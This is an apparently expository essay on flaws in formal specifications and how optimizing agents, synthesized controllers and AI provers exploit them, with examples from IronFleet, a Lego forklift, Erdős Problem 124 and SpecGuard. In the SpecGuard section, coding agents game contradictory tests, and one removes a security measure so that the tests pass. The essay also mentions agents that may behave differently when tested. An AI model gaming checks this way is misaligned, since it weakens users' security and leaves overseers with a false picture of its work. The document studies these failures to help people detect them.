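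The fault in Chapar was an encoding error. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post announcing a new photo could also see the photo. After finding the post, it tested for the post again instead of the photo, so the check was vacuous and could never fail.

Two of the three systems had a specification fault after their developers had finished the proofs. Three systems are too few to calculate an error rate. Neither fault had made the servers return wrong results, because a weak specification does no harm while the program happens to be correct. As Fonseca and colleagues point out, a verified component fails only if it has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug.

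### Example runs as a substitute

People who know LTL are much better at judging a single run than at writing a formula, so it makes sense to show them runs, but the choice of runs matters a lot. Suppose the engineer wrote ¬*stairs* instead of G ¬*stairs*. Over ten steps, the two formulas differ on 511 of the 1,024 possible patterns of stair use. A random pattern exposes the error about half the time, and five random patterns expose it 97% of the time, provided the manager judges each one correctly. Recordings of a robot that correctly avoids the stairs would never expose it.

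Participants in the 2024 study chose their own runs, and many approved a flawed specification after drawing only winning ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that software should supply runs that only just satisfy the specification, since these are likely to include edge cases. Signal temporal logic suits this because it can measure how close a run comes to violating a formula.

Explanations can also help people find errors. Wickström (2025), in *Computer Says No*, presents software that explains in English why a run violates a temporal formula and quotes values from the run. One of the post's examples shows the benefit, apparently by accident. The printed formula requires B to be less than C, but according to the error message, B must be greater than C and the values were 13 and 15. Those values satisfy the printed formula, so the formula and the message can't both be right. Quoting the values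 makes the mismatch much easier to notice.

Some errors never show up in example runs. If the only propositions are *shelf*, *desk* and *stairs*, no run can show that the robot forgot the parcel. A finite run also can't violate F *desk*, because the robot might still get to the desk later. Wickström's software deals with this by reporting "probably false" after a set number of steps.

### Relations between verdicts

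Testers who don't know the right answer to any single test may still know how two answers should be related. Barr and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation. For example, a rule that applies at all times should still hold after the beginning of a run is removed. The formula ¬*stairs* accepts a run in which the robot starts in the corridor and then enters the stairwell, but rejects the same run without the first step, so it can't express a permanent ban.

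Similarly, swapping two visits should sometimes change the verdict of a rule about their order. Swapping the shelf and the desk throughout a run never changes the verdict of F *shelf* ∧ F *desk*, so the formula can't specify their order. Vacuity checks miss both errors.

The author has to supply the relation, and may be able to do so despite having left the same knowledge out of the formula. An author who left out the G, for example, will probably say yes if asked whether the rule should hold at all times. The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask, and there is no standard question for an unstated condition about parcels.

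### Proofs, second versions and mutations

Attempts to prove that a program met its specification missed about half of the known flaws in CLEVER. Looking for an absurd consequence of the specification can be more productive. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter, and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. This confirmed that the specification allowed a server to carry out the same request repeatedly. An engineer could likewise try to prove that ¬*stairs* keeps the robot off the stairs at step 5, and a solver would return a run in which the robot is on the stairs at that step. This method finds only the consequences that someone thinks to test.

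Another option, which the auditors of CLEVER chose, is to use an independent second version. For temporal formulas, a solver can compare the two. Software testers call this second version a pseudo-oracle, an idea that Barr and colleagues trace to Davis and Weyuker. Suppose two specialists each get 28% of their formulas wrong, independently, and two wrong formulas have the same meaning a third of the time (the third is a guess). The pair will agree on a right formula in 52% of cases and on a wrong one in 2.6%, so about 5% of the formulas they agree on are wrong. In the equation for approved specifications, d is 91% and f is 28%.

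That false alarm rate is less of a problem than it looks. When the formulas differ, the solver can produce a run that satisfies only one of them, and the manager can decide whether that run should be allowed. The assumption that the specialists make errors independently is more doubtful, because some sentences mislead everyone. If the error rate were 10% for half of the sentences and 46% for the rest, about 6% of the agreed formulas would be wrong. The share would be higher if people tended to make the same mistake, such as leaving out the G. Comparing the formulas also can't reveal an intent error, since both specialists start from the same English sentence.

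Mutation needs only one author. Software makes a small change to the formula, such as adding a G or moving a bracket, and a solver looks for a run on which the old and new versions disagree. The author then decides which verdict is right:

| Written | Mutation | Run that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| ¬*stairs* | G ¬*stairs* | Corridor, then stairs |
| F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* | F (*shelf* ∧ F *desk*) | Desk, then shelf forever |

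The manager would reject both runs, although the written formulas allow them. Vacuity checks also alter the formula, but they compare the results of the original and altered versions on a system instead of asking the author. The method depends on the software trying the right change, and a long formula can be changed in many ways.

Fonseca and colleagues mutated the program instead. Their software disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the original code was doing something that the specification doesn't require. On average, the software found the gap about duplicates after 18 attempts with one IronFleet function, 377 with another and 8,015 with a third. It needed so many attempts because several changes had to match before the altered program would pass.

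Someone then has to decide whether each surviving change reveals a fault in the specification or behavior it was meant to allow. IronFleet's developers and the people testing their system disagreed about this. Mutating the program also can't reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the specification. If the robot's software doesn't represent parcels, disabling parts of it won't show that parcels are missing from the formula.

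## What happens when an agent optimizes a flawed specification

An error in a specification does no harm until a system acts on it. The same is true of a spreadsheet, where a wrong cell matters only if someone uses its value and the value is wrong by enough to change a decision. A budget of $2 million that is $40 too high contains an error, but nobody will act differently because of it. The chance of harm is therefore a product, in which each factor assumes the ones before it:

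P(harm) = P(error) × P(a system or person acts on it) × P(the difference matters)

Error rates measure only the first factor, and the second can be small when people write the software by hand. IronFleet's programmers, for example, had no wish to use the gap in its specification about duplicate requests. A learning agent, by contrast, looks for whatever behavior earns the highest reward, even if the formula's author never thought of it.

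### Random choice and cheapest choice

Suppose the parcel robot is at the shelf and has 20 steps to reach the desk. At each step it either moves or waits. The corridor route takes 10 moves, and a route through a room where people are meeting takes two. The manager would object to the second route, but she never mentioned the room, so both routes satisfy F (*shelf* ∧ X F *desk*).

There are 184,756 ways to spread 10 moves over 20 steps and 190 ways to spread 2. The share q of satisfying behaviors that the manager would reject is 190 out of 184,946, or 0.1%. A robot that chose among them at random would disturb the meeting about once in a thousand deliveries. A robot that is rewarded more for arriving sooner would disturb it every time, because the fastest schedule goes through the meeting room.

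The size of q does not affect the second robot. A perfect optimizer chooses an unintended behavior with probability 1 if that behavior scores best on its objective, and with probability 0 otherwise. Optimization can therefore also lower the risk. If the route through the meeting room took 12 moves, it would account for 125,970 schedules, or 41% of the new total, and the fastest robot would use none of them.

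If the time and effort a behavior takes were unrelated to what people want, the easiest behavior would be unintended with probability q, the same as a random one. But people mostly need rules against behaviors that save time or effort, such as cutting through a meeting or leaving the parcel behind. Forgetting such a rule makes an easier behavior available.

Real agents can't examine every behavior. Suppose an agent tries n behaviors at random, each with probability q of being unintended, and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose also that every unintended behavior scores better than every intended one. The probability that the agent keeps an unintended behavior is then 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1%, that is 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

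A shield doesn't prevent this if its own formula has a gap. If the G is missing from G ¬*stairs*, an agent optimizing for speed will use the stairs whenever they are quicker.

### When doing nothing satisfies the formula

The manager might ask the robot to deliver every parcel it picks up:

G (*pick* → F *deliver*)

A robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies this formula vacuously. If each move incurs a small penalty, no behavior can score better than standing still. The formula lacks a requirement that the robot pick up waiting parcels, such as G (*waiting* → F *pick*).

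Assumptions about the surroundings can create a similar gap. Suppose people often stand in the doorway between the shelf and the desk. The robot can't promise deliveries if they never move, so the engineer writes that if the doorway is clear again and again, the robot must deliver again and again:

G F *clear* → G F *deliver*

"If A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the formula means the same as

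F G ¬*clear* ∨ G F *deliver*.

The robot can now satisfy the formula in two ways. It can keep delivering parcels, which means moving forever, or it can drive into the doorway and park there. The sensor reports the doorway as clear only when nothing is in it, so *clear* never becomes true again. Even if moves carry no penalty, an algorithm that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula will prefer parking, which can't fail, to delivering parcels with a gripper that may break. The engineer could prevent this by defining *clear* to mean that no person is in the doorway.

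*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a minimal example of the problem. For any requirement φ and a signal *out* that the system controls, adding the assumption F *out* turns the requirement into F *out* → φ, which is equivalent to G ¬*out* ∨ φ. The system can satisfy this formula by never switching *out* on, whatever φ requires.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

This happens in reactive synthesis, where engineers use software to build a controller directly from a specification. The software treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller wins if it meets its guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions, so it can also win by making the assumptions impossible to satisfy.

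*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift with a sensor that detects whether it is at a station. An early specification made two assumptions, which look like this in LTL:

- G (*stopping* → (*station* ↔ X *station*)): while the forklift stands still, the sensor's reading doesn't change.
- G (*forward* → F ¬*station*): if the forklift moves forward, it eventually leaves the station.

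Both assumptions seem true of forklifts, but the synthesized controller drove forward one step and, if the sensor still detected the station, stopped for good. The first assumption then required the sensor to keep detecting the station, while the second required it to stop detecting it. No environment can satisfy both, so the controller counted as meeting its specification. The second assumption should probably have applied only if the forklift kept moving forward.

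A specification is well-separated if the controller cannot force the environment to violate an assumption. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test for this with the synthesis algorithm itself. The software replaces the controller's guarantees with one that nothing can satisfy, then looks for a winning controller. If it finds one, that controller can win only by making the environment break an assumption.

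Maoz and Ringert (2016) analyzed 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and concluded that a lack of well-separation is "a common problem". For *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 computer science students who worked in pairs and wrote 88 specifications in a semester for simulated robots and traffic lights. Of these, 12% were unrealizable, which the teams learned as soon as they ran the software. Six of the ten teams also wrote specifications that weren't well-separated, and in many cases they noticed only after watching the controller run for a while.

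One of these teams had assumed that an engine fault would disappear as soon as the robot reached the origin of its map. The environment's behavior can't depend on the robot's next move, so the robot could break the assumption by driving to the origin during a fault. In LTL, the team wrote G (*origin* → ¬*fault*) but needed G (*origin* → X ¬*fault*). Omitting an X is a familiar mistake, but here it let the controller break the assumption and so avoid having to meet any of its requirements.

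Conner and colleagues found a related fault in software that decides what a robot does next when an action succeeds or fails. They synthesized controllers for tasks that included making coffee and flying a quadcopter. When the specifications combined a fairness assumption about retries with a memory of unfinished actions, some of the resulting controllers met their specification but could enter a loop from which they couldn't reach the goal. They therefore check each controller for such loops and for deadlocks, and their software won't install one that fails.

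Researchers have also changed the rules of the synthesis game. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) requires that the environment can always still meet its assumptions about what must keep happening. A robot that parks in the doorway forever would lose. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could.

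These methods rule out only behavior that interferes with an assumption, so they would accept the robot that never picks up a parcel, which interferes with none. In the student project, all participants reported bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated.

### Erdős Problem 124

A theorem prover can also exploit a loophole in a formal statement, since any valid proof counts, however short. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, overnight on several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. As he recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, an email the next morning reported that Aristotle had solved Problem 124. It had worked from the Lean statement in Formal Conjectures.

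The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these numbers, the question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. For example, 25 = (1 + 3 + 9) + (1 + 4) + 7.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a later version of the formal text, separates two forms of the question. In the form Aristotle solved, each base may contribute its zeroth power, 1. In the other, the exponents must start higher. If the exponents start at 1, the only way to write 25 is 9 + 16.

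Two papers from 2026 differ on what was wrong with the original statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and call this a misformalization. Firsching and colleagues mention only that the formal statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't use.

The two papers describe different defects. The extra hypothesis was a mistake in the Lean text. It could have made the theorem easier to prove, but the proof didn't use it, so the result also holds without it.

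Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, explained in the chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that the weaker version came from Erdős. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Erdős then posed only the weaker one in two 1997 problem collections, so apart from the extra hypothesis, the Lean statement was faithful to a published problem.

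Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation. If so, Problem 124 contained an intent error. Otherwise, it was an easy problem that few people had tried. Erdős, who could have settled the question, died shortly before the collections appeared.

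"Exploited" is also too strong for what Aristotle did. It received only one version of the problem, so it couldn't have picked the easier one. People became suspicious because the solution was so short. Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition problem, which is unusual for a problem open for almost 30 years.

### Coding tasks with a contradictory test

Coding agents often receive two specifications of the same task, a description in English and a set of tests. If a faulty test contradicts the description, no program can satisfy both. The agent can report the conflict or do whatever makes the tests pass.

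In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), one task asked an agent to keep a security measure that resets a visitor's session identifier. A corrupted test contradicted this instruction, so the agent deleted the line that reset the identifier and accurately reported that all tests passed. The researchers built tasks of this kind from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them 81% of the time.

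Their system, SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent matches the tests to the specification. Lean's kernel then checks a proof that any program that agrees with the specification must fail at least one test.

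Biyani and Dvijotham tried SpecGuard on 349 tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, and on the same tasks with the original tests. For comparison, they asked a model to judge directly whether each task was consistent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the corrupted tasks, while the direct judge wrongly cleared 39.8%.

SpecGuard reached no verdict on another 34.9% of tasks, so the value of this seemingly large advantage depends on what people do with those tasks. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 20% of tasks have a faulty test before the check.

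| Tasks withheld from the agent | Faulty tasks caught | Sound tasks withheld | Faulty share of the tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in which SpecGuard finds a conflict | 57% | 6% | 10% |
| Those, plus the ones without a verdict | About 92% | About 24% | 3% |
| Those in which the judge finds a conflict | 60% | 2% | 9% |

SpecGuard does better than the judge only if people also withhold the tasks it couldn't decide, which means withholding about a quarter of the sound tasks. If an agent cheated on 81% of the remaining faulty tasks, it would cheat on 8% of all remaining tasks under the first rule and 2% under the second. When an agent cheats this often, the chance of a bad outcome is close to the chance that an error exists.

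SpecGuard also produces a proof that people can check without trusting the model that wrote it. But the proof is only as reliable as the translations into Lean. In a manual audit of 60 successful certificates, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. SpecGuard also treats the description as correct, so it can't find an intent error in it.

The researchers planted the faults in the 349 tasks, so these figures don't show how often real tasks are faulty. They also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in software projects. SpecGuard found nine of them, eight with a proof. It wrongly judged one to be free of conflict and reached no verdict on the other twelve.

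### From these systems to learning agents

None of these systems learned its behavior from a temporal formula, so applying the results to the parcel robot needs some justification. A synthesis algorithm searches every possible strategy, while a robot that learns by trial and error can exploit a gap in the specification only if it finds the gap while exploring. Such a robot may never learn that parking in the doorway is rewarded if it seldom stops for long.

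The synthesis algorithm, however, does not inherently favor shortcuts. In the forklift study, each of the controller's moves met a guarantee, worked toward one or blocked an assumption, and any of these counted as winning. A learning agent that receives a penalty for each move is constantly pushed toward the option with the lowest penalty, so once it has found a gap, further training makes it use the gap more often. Numerical rewards create the same pressure. For example, the hungry agent did best by staying at the water.

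The third factor, whether the difference matters, varies widely. A robot that stands still is useless but seldom dangerous, and its owner soon notices. The fault is harder to notice when the robot delivers every parcel but goes through the meeting room each time, because it appears to be working well, especially to someone who sees only the delivery times.

### Exploitation as a test

If a strong optimizer finds gaps that people overlook, engineers can let the agent optimize the formula in a simulation, watch what it does, and correct the formula before errors have real consequences. Random trial runs would reveal the route through the meeting room about once in a thousand attempts, while an agent trained for speed would reveal it immediately.

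Alexeev's experience with provers supports this idea. The formal version of Problem 480 required *m* to be nonzero instead of *n*, and Aristotle exposed the mistake by finding a counterexample that depended on it. In Problem 56, mathematicians had found a real counterexample in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters like 2, which revealed that the problem lacked a hypothesis. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run provers on their collection for the same reason.

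The method works poorly for errors that make a task impossible instead of easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 Lean statements that were unprovable because of a known fault, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Each prover still failed on at least 85% of the corrected statements, so failure is almost no evidence that a statement is faulty. Also searching for a disproof helps, and a solver can check whether any run satisfies a temporal formula.

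A simulation can also omit what its author overlooked. The students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's project had to program their own simulated surroundings, which had to satisfy the specification's assumptions for the test to be useful. Such a simulation can't show that an assumption is false in the real world. If the manager's engineer simulates an office without meetings, a robot that drives through the empty room looks efficient. One team had believed that everything worked because some problems occurred only once in many runs. Another team changed its simulation to make rare events more frequent.

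The optimizer in the test has to be at least as strong as the one in use. In the example with q = 0.1%, a test with 100 tries finds the gap only 10% of the time, while an agent that later makes 10,000 tries will almost certainly find it. A more capable agent might also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently.

Even a good test reveals only the gap that is easiest to exploit. Once the engineer has ruled out the meeting room, the robot may turn to the next shortcut, so she has to repeat the test until the easiest behavior is one the manager accepts. Each correction can also introduce a new error. When Alexeev added the missing hypothesis to Problem 56, he made an off-by-one mistake. The result also holds only for the conditions in the simulation. If a door that was shut there is open in the office, a different route becomes the easiest.
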